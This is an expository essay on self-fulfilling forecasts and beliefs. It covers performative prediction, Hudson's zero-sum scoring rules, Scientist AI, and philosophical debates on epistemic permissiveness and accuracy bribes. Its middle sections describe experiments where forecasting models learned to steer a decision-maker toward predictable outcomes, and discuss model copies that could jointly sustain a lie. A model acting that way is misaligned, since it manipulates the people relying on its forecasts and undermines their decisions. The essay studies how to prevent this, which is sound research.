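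How quickly the drift in Kosoy's example happens depends on how the system learns. If it retrains only on a large batch of recent events, the share of A falls by 1% per round and halves after 69 rounds. If it learns from its entire history, each new event counts for less, and halving the share would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many events as it has already seen. So the drift is certain in theory, but in practice it could be anything from rapid to too slow to matter. It would be much faster if A failed more often.

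A different problem arises when a decision depends on a cut-off. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. As with the school's tutors, no single forecast is correct, and training keeps moving the forecast back and forth across 70%. If the updates are small, the forecast stays close to 70%, which is possible only if about 70% of these patients die.

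A system that took its influence into account and steered its readers would do more harm here than one that treated outcomes as fixed. It would minimize its Brier loss, at 0.13, by announcing exactly 70%, so that nobody of this type gets the extra care and 90% die. Treating outcomes as fixed still leaves the death rate far above the 20% the unit could achieve.

### Making forecasters compete

The unit could ask for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower death rate. But the forecaster may then be able to lower her expected loss by lying, which is the problem Othman and Sandholm found. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without. If she reports this honestly, the unit gives the care, and her expected Brier loss is 0.16. If she falsely says 95% with care, the unit withholds it, and her expected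 loss falls to 0.09.

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by asking at least two forecasters and paying each one only for doing better than the others. If there are n forecasters, the score of forecaster i is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − (the sum of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters)/(n − 1),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule for which higher is better, and pᵢ is her forecast for the option that the unit chose. With two forecasters and the Brier loss, each one's score is her rival's loss minus her own. The scores always add up to zero, so the rule is called *zero-sum*.

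Suppose both forecasters know the true chances, and the unit believes the more hopeful forecast for each option. If both falsely say 95% with care, the unit withholds care and each forecaster has a loss of 0.09. But their scores are zero, as they would be if both had been honest, because the more predictable outcome helped them equally and neither gained an advantage over the other.

Now one of them can gain by telling the truth. If she says 20% for the case where care is given, the unit believes her and gives the care. Her expected loss is 0.16 and her rival's is about 0.72, so she scores the difference, 0.56, and the shared lie is unstable. A forecaster also loses if she makes the worse option sound better than it is, because the unit then takes that option and her rival can beat her by giving the true figure.

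Hudson proved that if no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts, the decision-maker always gets her preferred option and all the forecasts for that option are honest. The decision-maker doesn't have to tell the forecasters which outcomes she likes, whereas paying them for results would require her to put a value on every outcome. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee both results for every possible set of preferences. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

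Ignoring the gloomier forecast may seem reckless, and a hospital might be unwilling to do it. Averaging the forecasts also works if there are two forecasters and the decision-maker maximizes expected value. It can fail with three or more forecasters, because one honest forecaster can't always outweigh several who are wrong.

Forecasters still have little incentive to be honest about rejected options. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, but she usually loses nothing unless the lie is so large that a rival can gain by getting the unit to choose that option. The unit could make every forecast honest by always choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree. In theory they would then never disagree, but if they made even tiny errors, the unit would be choosing treatments more or less at random. Hudson prefers to randomize only between options that the decision-maker finds acceptable,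 whereas Chen and colleagues needed every option, even a terrible one, to have some chance of being chosen.

The list of options also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, someone asks which restaurant she would enjoy most but doesn't specify what she would order. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her meal, leading her to order something cheap that she doesn't enjoy. Listing every dish at every restaurant solves this. She can ask the forecaster to compare one half of the list with the other, then keep splitting the better half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand dishes.

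The same idea can help the newspaper, which has no options to choose between. Suppose one system publishes a forecast p, and a second system receives it and makes its own forecast, which stays secret until the event is over. The first system is scored by how much its loss exceeds the second's. If the second system has the response map, it will forecast f(p), and the difference in loss will average (p − f(p))². The first system therefore does best by publishing a self-consistent forecast. Unlike the penalty that used two similar towns, this works for a single election. But all three honest forecasts of the bank run still earn the same score.

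### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the rule on a small artificial problem with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome for each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually picked the action that looked best. Hudson trained the forecasting models on a version of the logarithmic loss, and the calculation included the effect of their forecasts on the decision, so the models could lower their loss by influencing it.

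In the first experiment, models with no protection became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they had steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and from about that point the decision-maker stopped getting better results. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did the quality of her decisions. The differences were statistically significant.

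The steering reinforced itself. Once a model's forecast for some action was badly wrong, the model would incur a larger loss if the decision-maker chose that action, so training pushed it harder to steer the decision-maker away. The model then had fewer chances to learn the correct forecast for that action.

The second experiment compared three ways of retraining models that had already learned to steer. The first treated the decision as fixed. The second trained each model against an identical copy of itself and had almost the same effect as the first, as expected from the mathematics. The third produced two slightly different forecasts from one model by randomly switching off parts of it, and trained each against the other. This removed the steering faster and more completely than treating the decision as fixed, and led to better decisions, but its advantage over training against identical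 copies was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker chooses an action that both had been steering away from.

These results show that zero-sum training works when training would otherwise reward influence. The experiment rewarded influence by design, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces steering, and it didn't involve a forecasting system that people use. An influential forecast isn't evidence of steering either. FiveThirtyEight's mistaken forecast in 2018 seems to have moved market prices, but nothing suggests that the model had learned to move them.

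A company could look for steering by sealing some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does. If events were more predictable when people had read the forecasts than when the forecasts were sealed, the forecasts would be causing the difference. The company would still have to find out whether training had rewarded this or it was a side effect of useful advice.

### When the forecasters know different things

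Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one of the intensive care unit's forecasters knows nothing and says 50% for both options, and the unit averages the forecasts. The ignorant forecaster's Brier loss is 0.25 whatever the unit does. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 35% with care and 70% without, so the unit gives the care and her expected loss is 0.16. If she says 95% with care, the averages are 72.5% and 70%, so the unit withholds it and her expected loss is 0.09. Her rival's loss no longer cancels the benefit of a predictable outcome, so she again does better by lying.

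In a project report on the funding site Manifund, Hudson writes that private information made no difference in the experiments, but that a general theoretical solution is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. Using two copies of one model avoids the problem because they know the same things, but it creates another if the model reasons that its copy will give whatever answer it gives. The two would then always tie, so neither would expect to gain by exposing a shared lie. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce systems that consider only what their own answers cause, but a system that expects its copy to match its answers could behave identically throughout training.

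### Scientist AI

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of predictive system, called *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system is meant to understand the world without having goals in it, and one use would be to check whether another AI system's proposed action is dangerous.

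If the system has no goals, it has no reason to prefer a predictable world. But this alone doesn't determine what it should answer when its answer will affect the event. Suppose it knows the bank's response map perfectly, and the newspaper asks for the chance of a run and will print the reply. Answers of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if printed, and better theories about banks won't narrow these to one.

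The newspaper could avoid this problem by asking the system what the chance of a run would be if it printed 10%, and what it would be if it printed 90%. Each question has a single correct answer, provided that readers see only the printed figure and not the system's replies. The system could then report the chance of a run for every figure the newspaper might print, and the editor would choose which forecast to publish. But the system would have to predict how readers would react to figures that nobody has ever printed, so its answers might be poor. The editor would also have to choose between several forecasts that would each be accurate if printed, knowing that her choice would decide how many banks failed.

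## If either belief would come true, does the evidence leave one free to choose?

The newspaper's editor could print any of three forecasts and be right. People can have the same kind of choice about their own beliefs. Philosophers mostly discuss this in terms of outright belief instead of probabilities, so a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it (believe that it is false) or suspend judgement. Suppose someone knows that believing a claim would make it true and that disbelieving it would make it false. It isn't obvious whether she ought to do one rather than the other, or which one.

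William James argued in his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe" that believing something on insufficient evidence can be acceptable where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong. In James's example, a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If every passenger believed that the others would rise with him, they would all rise and the robbers would lose. If the passengers wait for evidence of this before believing it, they will never get any.

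Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, notes that later examples differ from James's in two ways. The belief of James's passengers makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and James defended such beliefs partly by the good they would do. Later philosophers asked whether a belief like this could be reasonable as a belief, whatever its benefits. They call this *epistemic* rationality, as opposed to the *practical* rationality of actions.

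In Morten Dahlback's example, neither belief benefits you, and whichever one you hold is guaranteed to come true. A demon who never lies and can read your mind is about to toss a coin. He will make it land heads if you believe it will land heads, and tails if you believe it will land tails. If you have no belief either way, he will toss it fairly. You don't care how it lands.

### Velleman on intentions

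In 1989 the philosopher J. David Velleman argued that people are in much this position whenever they decide what to do. On his view, an intention is a belief about your own future action that makes itself true. People want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. Suppose you are wondering whether to spend the evening at the cinema or at home. You will do whichever you conclude you will do, so either conclusion would be right, although only one of these things will happen. Velleman called this *epistemic freedom*. He thought it explained why the future seems open to someone making a decision, even if earlier causes have already determined what she will do.

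An obvious objection is that you would be forming the belief before you had any evidence for it. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, sets out Velleman's reply. We follow evidence to reach true beliefs. For that, you may well need evidence to keep a belief, but you don't need it before you form the belief. You only need evidence that the belief would be true if you formed it. You have that when you are deciding about the cinema, and once you form the belief, you also have evidence that it is true. James had defended faith that runs ahead of the evidence, but Velleman said that such a believer is really "running toward the evidence".

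This reply explains why neither belief would be a mistake, but not how you come to hold one rather than the other, since the guarantee is the same for both. Velleman answered that you pick the one you prefer. Wanting to see the film is no evidence that you will see it, but he thought you needed no further evidence once you knew that either belief would be true if you held it.

Many philosophers deny that anyone can believe something just because she wants to. Bernard Williams argued that if you knew you had acquired a belief without regard to its truth, you couldn't see it as a belief about how things are. Barbara Winters pointed out that this argument shows at most that you couldn't keep a belief without regard to its truth. Velleman's believer acquires her belief because of a wish, but she keeps it on the evidence she has from then on.

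### The argument against uniqueness

Even if nobody can choose her beliefs, two conflicting beliefs might both be reasonable. Raleigh, in *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, makes only this weaker claim, because a person can have permission to believe something without being able to bring herself to believe it. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a claim. Applied to the demon's coin, the argument against it goes like this:

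1. You know that if you believe the coin will land heads, your belief will be true, and that the same goes for tails.
2. If you know that a belief would be true if you held it, it is rational for you to hold it.
3. So it is rational for you to believe heads, and it is also rational for you to believe tails.
4. You have the same evidence whichever you go on to believe.
5. So one body of evidence allows two conflicting beliefs, and uniqueness is false.

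The argument depends mostly on its second step, which can be called the guarantee principle. Matthew Kopec, whose example of a televised election forecast appeared earlier, used a similar principle against uniqueness in 2015, and so did Dahlback. Drake thinks the verdict on such cases is clear enough without any general principle.

Raleigh qualifies this argument. If a trusted authority on rationality told you, wrongly, that the guarantee was no basis for belief, you might lose your permission to believe even though the guarantee still held. The argument also doesn't permit you to believe both heads and tails, just as a law that lets someone marry Jack and lets her marry Jill doesn't let her marry both.

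Timing can also be a problem, because if the demon needed a moment to make your belief true, you would knowingly believe a falsehood until it did. The coin case arguably doesn't have this problem, because a belief about a later toss is true all along if the coin lands as you believed.

In Raleigh's own example, which involves no demon or delay, an android has just been switched on and has only built-in beliefs. One of them is that all its beliefs are built in. The android also knows that it can form new beliefs, and that if it came to believe "I have at least one belief that wasn't built in," that belief would be true because it was new. Raleigh concludes that the android can rationally either keep its old belief or form the new one that contradicts it.

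The coin also seems to refute evidentialism, the view that only evidence bears on what one ought to believe. Your evidence gives heads an even chance, which normally isn't enough for believing it. If you may believe heads anyway, something other than evidence for heads must permit it. Andrew Reisner has argued this way. Unlike a bribe, the guarantee concerns whether your belief would be true, but it doesn't make heads more likely than tails. Reisner therefore takes it to be a reason that bears on truth without being evidence.

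A defender of uniqueness might accept this and say that uniqueness was always a claim about evidence alone. Drake doubts that many would want to defend it that way, since they would have to admit that rationality as a whole allows both beliefs.

### Why not suspend judgement?

The natural alternative is to suspend judgement about the coin, as people should in ordinary cases when their reasons are balanced. Suppose Carl sees a car pull into his drive and knows two friends who own cars exactly like it. He has no more reason to think that one friend is driving than the other, so he should suspend judgement about which one it is. The philosopher Roger White compares forming a belief on evidence that doesn't settle the matter to taking a pill that gives you a belief at random. A Harvard seminar handout, *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), describes a view inspired by Mark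 Schroeder on which having balanced reasons is itself a reason to suspend judgement.

Drake tests this with the case of Ian, who has a life-threatening illness. Ian knows that he will survive if he believes he will, and that he will die if he believes he won't. He also knows that his quality of life would be very poor if he survived, so he is torn about whether he wants to. Drake includes this detail to stop readers from approving of the belief just because it would save Ian's life. In a lighter version, Hannah is about to try a handstand on a whim. Her belief about whether she will succeed determines whether she does, and she doesn't care either way.

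Carl should suspend judgement because he could easily be wrong, but Ian can't be wrong if he forms a belief. Even White's random pill would certainly give him a true one. People usually have to balance believing truths against avoiding falsehoods. Suspending judgement only avoids falsehoods, while Ian can do both by believing. Requiring him to suspend judgement would make him pass up a truth for the sake of a rule meant to lead people to the truth, which Drake calls "superstitious rule-worship", a phrase borrowed from J. J. C. Smart. Drake says only that Ian may form a belief, not that he has to.

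Suspending judgement isn't always a stable option. In an example of Antill's, an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe you are going to be a millionaire. Suppose you have no other chance of becoming one. If you suspend judgement, you know that you don't have the belief and so won't get the money. As Tal and Silva point out in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, you then have conclusive evidence that you won't be a millionaire, and you should move from suspending judgement to disbelief. You can go on suspending judgement about the demon's coin, however, because the coin is fair if you do.

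The person who ends up disbelieving has excellent evidence for her disbelief, but she has missed out on a million dollars. Similarly, Merton's student has good evidence that he will fail once his certainty of failing has kept him from studying. Nottelmann and de Bruin (2019) argue in *Impermissible Self-Rationalizing Pessimism* that people sometimes deserve criticism for a belief even when their evidence supports it well. An evidentialist can agree that the student has harmed himself, as long as the criticism is practical and doesn't imply that he has misjudged his chances.

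### Getting a true belief and finding out what is true

Drake's case against suspending judgement relies on the common idea that belief aims at truth. Antill thinks this idea confuses two aims. One is to acquire a true belief. The other is to believe what is true, which here means finding out whether the coin will land heads and believing accordingly. Normally your belief has no effect on the coin, so you achieve both aims or neither. Given the demon's promise, however, you know that whichever belief you form will be true, but you don't know how the coin will land. Similarly, if someone asks you "heads or tails?", you can know that either answer would be right and still not have an answer.

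Antill holds that only the second aim is the aim of belief. A reason good enough to settle that the coin will land heads must also rule out tails, because the coin can't land both ways. The demon's promise supports neither outcome over the other, so it can't settle the question. Actions are different, because two incompatible actions can be equally good. Thirst can be a sufficient reason to drink lemonade and an equally sufficient reason to drink iced tea.

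Antill therefore rejects the guarantee principle. He supports this by comparing belief with guessing. If the demon had asked for a guess and promised to make it correct, the promise would be all you needed. Believing that the coin will land heads takes more, because it means taking the question to be settled.

Antill admits that he hasn't fully argued for the second aim over the first. Once you believe heads, you have all the evidence you could want that the coin will land heads, so your belief meets the stricter standard too. The dispute is about how you get from having no belief to having one. Antill's argument is persuasive as an account of reasoning, since nobody could reason from the promise to heads in particular, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of someone who already believes heads.

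He also doubts that a preference could fill the gap, as Velleman supposed. If morality allows you to volunteer for either the Red Cross or a soup kitchen, you can choose the Red Cross because you would like to learn first aid, which is a reason to act even though it isn't a moral one. But wanting a million dollars is not a reason to think that you will get it. Antill's own proposal, that one should believe whatever would be best if true, is meant to show how the value of an outcome could be the right kind of reason for belief.

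Anantharaman (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, goes further and denies that epistemic rationality governs these cases. On this view, epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, and forming a self-fulfilling belief feels different from forming an ordinary one, follows different norms and has a different relation to evidence. So even if you are free to believe heads or tails, that doesn't threaten uniqueness, which concerns epistemic rationality. But "truths that don't depend on the mind" excludes too much if taken literally, since people can have good or bad evidence about their own moods and habits. The claim is more plausible if it excludes only truths that depend on the belief in question.

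### The toothbrush

Chad Marxen argues against the guarantee principle with an example. Suppose you wouldn't normally replace your toothbrush for another month, so you will almost certainly use it again. You also know that if you became convinced you would never use it again, you would throw it away. That belief would then be true, so the guarantee principle counts it as rational, although nearly everyone would call it absurd.

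Marxen argues in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that if it is rational for you to believe something, it is rational for you to act as if it is probably true. A driver whose passenger has an excellent sense of direction can rationally believe her when she says that the next exit is fastest, so he can rationally take it. The word "probably" is needed because a woman can rationally believe, on her parents' word, that she was born in England, but it would be foolish to bet her home on it to win a dollar. As things stand, you have no good reason to go out and replace a toothbrush that you will probably use tonight, so by Marxen's test it isn't rational to believe that you will never use it again.

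Drake could avoid this example, because the principle that Drake offers as one way to defend Ian applies only when the evidence doesn't decisively support the opposite belief, and here it does. But Marxen's test is also a problem for the claim that you may believe either side in the coin case. Suppose that before you have formed any belief, someone offers you a bet on heads and another on tails. Each pays you $1 if you win and costs you $2 if you lose. Anyone who thinks heads is 90% likely should take the first bet, and anyone who thinks tails is 90% likely should take the second. If it is already rational for you to believe heads and rational for you to believe tails, each bet should be rational too. But the coin is fair as long as you believe neither, so each bet loses 50 cents on average, and taking both is certain to lose $1.

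A defender can reply that you should form the belief first and bet afterwards, when you will know how the coin is going to land. Whether this is enough depends on what "rational for you to believe" means. Marxen applies the phrase to beliefs that you may not yet hold. In this sense, it can be rational for someone to believe that she is outgoing even if she has never thought about it. The defender therefore has to say that being permitted to believe heads doesn't yet permit you to act on it.

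Marxen's other objection, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* (2021), starts from the logical principle that if it is rational to believe one thing, it is rational to believe that either it or something else is true. For example, someone who can rationally believe that it is Tuesday can rationally believe that it is Tuesday or Wednesday. Marxen argues that this principle conflicts with the claim that it is rational to believe whatever would be likely if you believed it.

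The toothbrush example illustrates the clash. Take the claim "Either I will never use this toothbrush again or I will win the lottery tonight." If it is rational to believe the first half, it is rational to believe the whole. But you could believe the whole without believing the first half, and then you wouldn't throw the toothbrush away. The whole claim is therefore very unlikely and would stay unlikely if you believed it, so it is supported by neither evidence nor a guarantee of truth. Marxen keeps the logical principle and gives up the other. He concludes that rationality is fundamentally a guide to truths that don't depend on our believing them, rather than to acquiring true beliefs.

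Silva (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, argues that at least some of these beliefs are rational without strong evidence, and that this does not conflict with a compelling version of the logical principle. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the principle only to beliefs that someone already holds. If you have thrown the toothbrush away and believe you will never use it again, you have plenty of evidence for the claim about the toothbrush or the lottery, and you can safely add it to your beliefs.

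This restriction is reasonable, because people draw conclusions from what they believe, not from what they might have believed. But it has the odd result that it could be rational to believe the bold claim about the toothbrush and irrational to believe only the weaker claim that follows from it, even though weaker claims are usually safer to believe. A defender can explain that only the bold belief would make you throw the toothbrush away.

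### Beliefs that would make themselves false

A belief can also make itself false. In an example by Roy Sorensen, a student passes an exam if and only if he studies, and he studies if and only if he isn't sure he will pass. If he becomes sure he will pass, he fails. If he believes he will fail, he studies and passes. Either belief would be false, so he seems unable to rationally believe anything about the result.

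The student is unsure whether he will pass, so he is going to study, and he knows that this means he will pass. His evidence is excellent, but the philosopher Earl Conee says he should suspend judgement. Conee called a similar claim "evident, but rationally unacceptable."

Raleigh uses cases like this against people who reject the guarantee principle. If they reject it because they think all that matters is whether the evidence shows that a claim is true as things stand, they must also allow the student to believe that he will pass, even though he knows that the belief would be false. Almost nobody wants to allow that, so it matters, at least sometimes, whether a belief would be true once someone held it.

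It doesn't follow that this is enough to make a belief rational. A belief might have to meet both conditions, with evidence in its favour beforehand and truth once someone holds it. The idea that belief aims at truth can therefore mean at least three things, which lead to different verdicts:

| What a rational belief requires | The demon's coin | Sorensen's student |
|---|---|---|
| Present evidence that the claim is true | Suspend judgement | May believe that he will pass, though he would then fail |
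| Knowledge that the belief would be true once held | May believe heads or tails | Suspend judgement |
| Both | Suspend judgement | Suspend judgement |

Only the second requirement is incompatible with uniqueness in the case of the coin. Someone who wants to keep uniqueness and avoid the bad advice to the student can adopt the third. She then has to reject the guarantee principle but accept its counterpart, that it is irrational to hold a belief you know would be false. This is consistent, because failing a condition can be enough to make a belief irrational even if meeting it isn't enough to make the belief rational. She still needs a reason to require evidence in advance when there is no risk of error, and Antill's distinction is the best one available.

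Tal and Silva examine a version of the combined requirement that they develop from Conee's work. It permits you to believe a claim only if your evidence strongly supports it and you are in a position to know it. The student can't know that he will pass, because he would have to believe it and his belief would be false. So the rule gives the right answer for the student, but the billionaire case is a problem for it. If you don't yet know what you will believe, your evidence may support neither answer, and under the rule you should then suspend judgement. As soon as you do, you have evidence that you won't be a millionaire, so you should disbelieve that you will be. The rule therefore recommends an attitude that you already know you would have to drop at once.

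That was also the complaint against following present evidence alone. A student who did so would believe he would pass, realise that he would now fail, give up the belief, and then have good evidence for it again. Tal and Silva aren't convinced that this endless revision would be irrational, since someone tracking changeable weather also has to revise her beliefs constantly. They conclude that the combined requirement has no clear advantage over following present evidence alone.

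Tal and Silva also consider dropping the demand for supporting evidence and asking only whether you are in a position to know. You could then believe either heads or tails, because you would know whichever you believed. The student still couldn't rationally be sure of passing. They argue that this remains a form of evidentialism, because your evidence about the demon's promise puts you in a position to know, and it is evidence about the coin even though it doesn't make heads more likely than tails. If they are right, an evidentialist can accept the guarantee principle and give up only uniqueness, and Reisner's argument fails.

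But the rule has implausible consequences in ordinary cases. Nobody can know something false, so the rule implies that no false belief is ever rational. A traveller who trusted a reliable timetable with one misprint would be irrational to believe the wrong departure time. A weaker version forbids a belief only if it is rational for you to think that you aren't in a position to know it, which permits the traveller's belief. But one-year-olds have no concept of knowledge, so it is never rational for them to think that they lack it. The weaker version therefore seems to make any belief rational for them.

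## Should one believe a falsehood if that makes one's other beliefs more accurate?

The beliefs in the last section affected only their own truth. A belief can also affect the truth of other beliefs, so someone who wants to be right about as much as possible may have a reason to get one thing wrong. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that credences are good to the extent that they are accurate, a view called accuracy-first epistemology. They borrow the methods of decision theory, which normally evaluates actions by how good their results are likely to be. In *epistemic decision theory*, the options are sets of credences, and the value of a set is its accuracy.

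This approach is attractive because it promises to explain rules of rationality instead of assuming them. One such rule is that credences should be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 40% that it will rain next week and also a credence of 40% that it won't. One of these will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so her Brier losses will add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she gave each 50%, they would add up to 0.50 either way. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved, for a range of ways of measuring accuracy, that for every incoherent set of credences, some other set is closer to the truth in every possible case.

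The weather doesn't depend on the forecaster's credences. Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that early work in this field considered only cases like that.

### Promotion, Leap and Imps

In 2013 Hilary Greaves asked what happens when credences do affect the facts. In one of her cases, Promotion, Alice is bad at hiding how confident she is, and her insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The drivers who avoided any road with a forecast jam had the same response map, so the only self-consistent credence, 50%, also has the lowest expected Brier loss.

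In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence x that he will succeed. Every credence is self-consistent, but only 0% and 100% have an expected loss of zero, as with the earlier forecasts that always came true. If accuracy is all that matters, he should be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and it makes no difference which. Greaves thought people would feel torn about this, because a credence of 60% also seems right for someone who has a 60% chance.

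The most troubling of her cases is Imps. Emily is walking in a garden and can clearly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x.

If Emily believes that the child in front of her is there, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is therefore 50%. Her loss is 0 for the child in front of her and 0.25 for each of the others, for a total of 2.5. If she manages to deny that the child is there, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her only loss is then 1, for the child she denies. Even with only five children in the summerhouse, denial would give her a lower total loss.

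For credences in between, her expected total loss is

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − 0.5x)(0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Her total loss rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so any doubt about the child in front of her lowers it, and complete denial lowers it most. Greaves called this an epistemic bribe.

### Evidence and causes

Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action by what it would be evidence for, while causal decision theorists evaluate it by what it would cause. Suppose a gene makes people both optimistic and healthy. A person's high credence that she will stay healthy would then be evidence that she has the gene, but adopting that credence wouldn't improve her health. An evidential theorist who cared about accuracy would count the correlation between the credence and good health as a reason to adopt the credence, and a causal theorist wouldn't.

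In Promotion, Leap and Imps, the credence is a cause of the outcome as well as evidence for it, so the two theories agree:

| Case | Self-consistent credences | Most accurate credences, on either theory |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | All | 0% or 100% |
| Imps | 100% for the child in view, 50% for each of the others | 0% for the child in view, 100% for each of the others |

Causal decision theory lets people disregard mere correlations. That doesn't help Emily, because her denial causes the ten children to come out. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, note that of Greaves's cases, only Imps is a problem for every version of the accuracy view she discusses.

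### Does the bribe make Emily more accurate?

Joyce and Brian Weatherson reply that Emily should refuse the bribe even if she cares only about accuracy. They object to counting just eleven of her credences, because those eleven commit her to many others. One of these is her credence that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outdoors or both indoors. If Emily believes her eyes, this credence is 50%, which is also the chance that the claim is true. If she takes the bribe, her credence is zero and the claim is certain to be true. The bribe does make some other credences more accurate. For example, her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 25% to 100%, which is correct.

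Joyce and Weatherson therefore score Emily's credences in every proposition about the answers to the eleven yes-or-no questions. The questions have 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sets of answers. For any selection of these sets, there is a proposition that one of them is correct, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions to score. Emily's average Brier loss over all of them is just under 0.25 if she believes her eyes, and 0.5 if she takes the bribe.

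The second figure is easier to explain. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain of a description in which the ten children are outdoors and the child in front of her isn't there. In the true description, all eleven are outdoors. She is right about any selection that contains both descriptions or neither, and completely wrong about the half of all selections that contain only one. No coherent set of credences could have a higher average loss.

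Adding more children to the summerhouse doesn't make the bribe the better option, since the honest loss always stays below 0.25 and the loss after the bribe stays at 0.5. The result holds for the Brier loss and for any other proper scoring rule that treats all propositions alike, scores a claim and its denial symmetrically, and always rewards a credence for being closer to the truth.

There is an ordinary reason to score combinations, apart from avoiding an unwelcome result. Suppose a weather forecaster is sure that one storm will pass through during the week, and gives it a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Her colleague says 0% for every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, her losses add up to 1.125 and his to only 1, although she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong. To credit her for knowing that a storm would come, the score must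 also cover whether there would be one at all.

However, the proof only covers someone who goes from believing a truth to being certain of a complete description that is false. Suppose instead that Emily lowers her credence that there is a child in front of her to 40%. Each of the other children then has an 80% chance of coming out, and she sets her credence for each to match. Her expected average loss over all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions is 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 if she believes the child is there, so she still does very slightly better by doubting what she can plainly see.

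Joyce and Weatherson concede that accepting other bribes can lower expected loss. In their example, someone knows that one claim has a 90% chance of being true and another has a 50% chance. If she raises her credence in the first to 91%, the second is certain to be true. If the claims are independent, accepting would cut her expected loss over all combinations of their truth values from about 0.15 to about 0.05. Joyce and Weatherson don't give a general answer for such cases, but they think it less obvious that accepting this bribe would be irrational.

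Selim Berker objects to all such trades, however small. He holds that whether a belief helps other beliefs to be true has no bearing on whether one ought to hold it. This would protect Emily, but Joyce and Weatherson think it would rule out too much. The forecaster who gave 40% to rain and 40% to no rain would improve her total accuracy by moving both credences to 50%, but one credence would get worse, because one of the two claims is false and she would be more confident of it. If no belief may get worse for the sake of the whole, she can refuse to make the change. Anyone who agrees with Berker therefore has to give up the accuracy argument for coherence, and Joyce and Weatherson suspect that the other arguments for coherence would fail as well.

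### Fitting beliefs to the world

Konek and Levinstein accept that the bribe would make Emily more accurate about the eleven children, but still think she would be irrational to have the credences it requires. They distinguish the act of adopting a set of credences from the state of having them.

To explain the difference, they use a story of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list wouldn't fix it. If the detective writes butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they make the world match what we want, whereas beliefs are good when they match the world. A detective who slipped butter into the man's basket to match her record would make the record accurate, but she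 wouldn't be doing good detective work.

When Konek and Levinstein evaluate a set of credences, they ignore the effects of adopting it. They think this is right for beliefs, though it would be absurd for actions. Someone who ignored the effects of turning on the oven would never cook, because leaving it off saves money on gas whether she is going to eat well tonight or go hungry. On Konek and Levinstein's view, a person's credences are irrational if, given her evidence, she should judge that some other credences are closer to the truth as things stand.

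If Emily takes the bribe, she should judge that all eleven children are outdoors. Credences of 100% in all eleven would then be closer to the truth than her own, so hers fail the test, even though adopting those credences would have kept some of the children inside. The only credences that pass are 100% for the child in view and 50% for each of the others. In Promotion only 50% passes, and in Leap every credence does. In all three cases, the credences that pass are the self-consistent ones.

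An account of which credences are good to have doesn't always give people a way to reach them. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is 70%, she should prefer 30%, but once she moves to 30% she should prefer 70% again, like the navigation app that kept alternating between those two forecasts. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality is about which states are good to be in, not about what people should do. Building a particle collider might improve the accuracy of a physicist's beliefs far more than any change of mind would, but failing to build one isn't a defect in those beliefs.

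The argument about Emily has an awkward step, because once she has convinced herself that the child isn't there, her own credences imply that she is perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add the rule that if you are certain of the objective chances, you should use them to estimate how accurate a set of credences is, even where your own credences differ. Emily can see the child, so by this rule she should count her denial as an error. But if the imps had instead rewarded her for being wrong about the chances themselves, the rule would give the wrong answer, and Konek and Levinstein don't claim that it covers every case.

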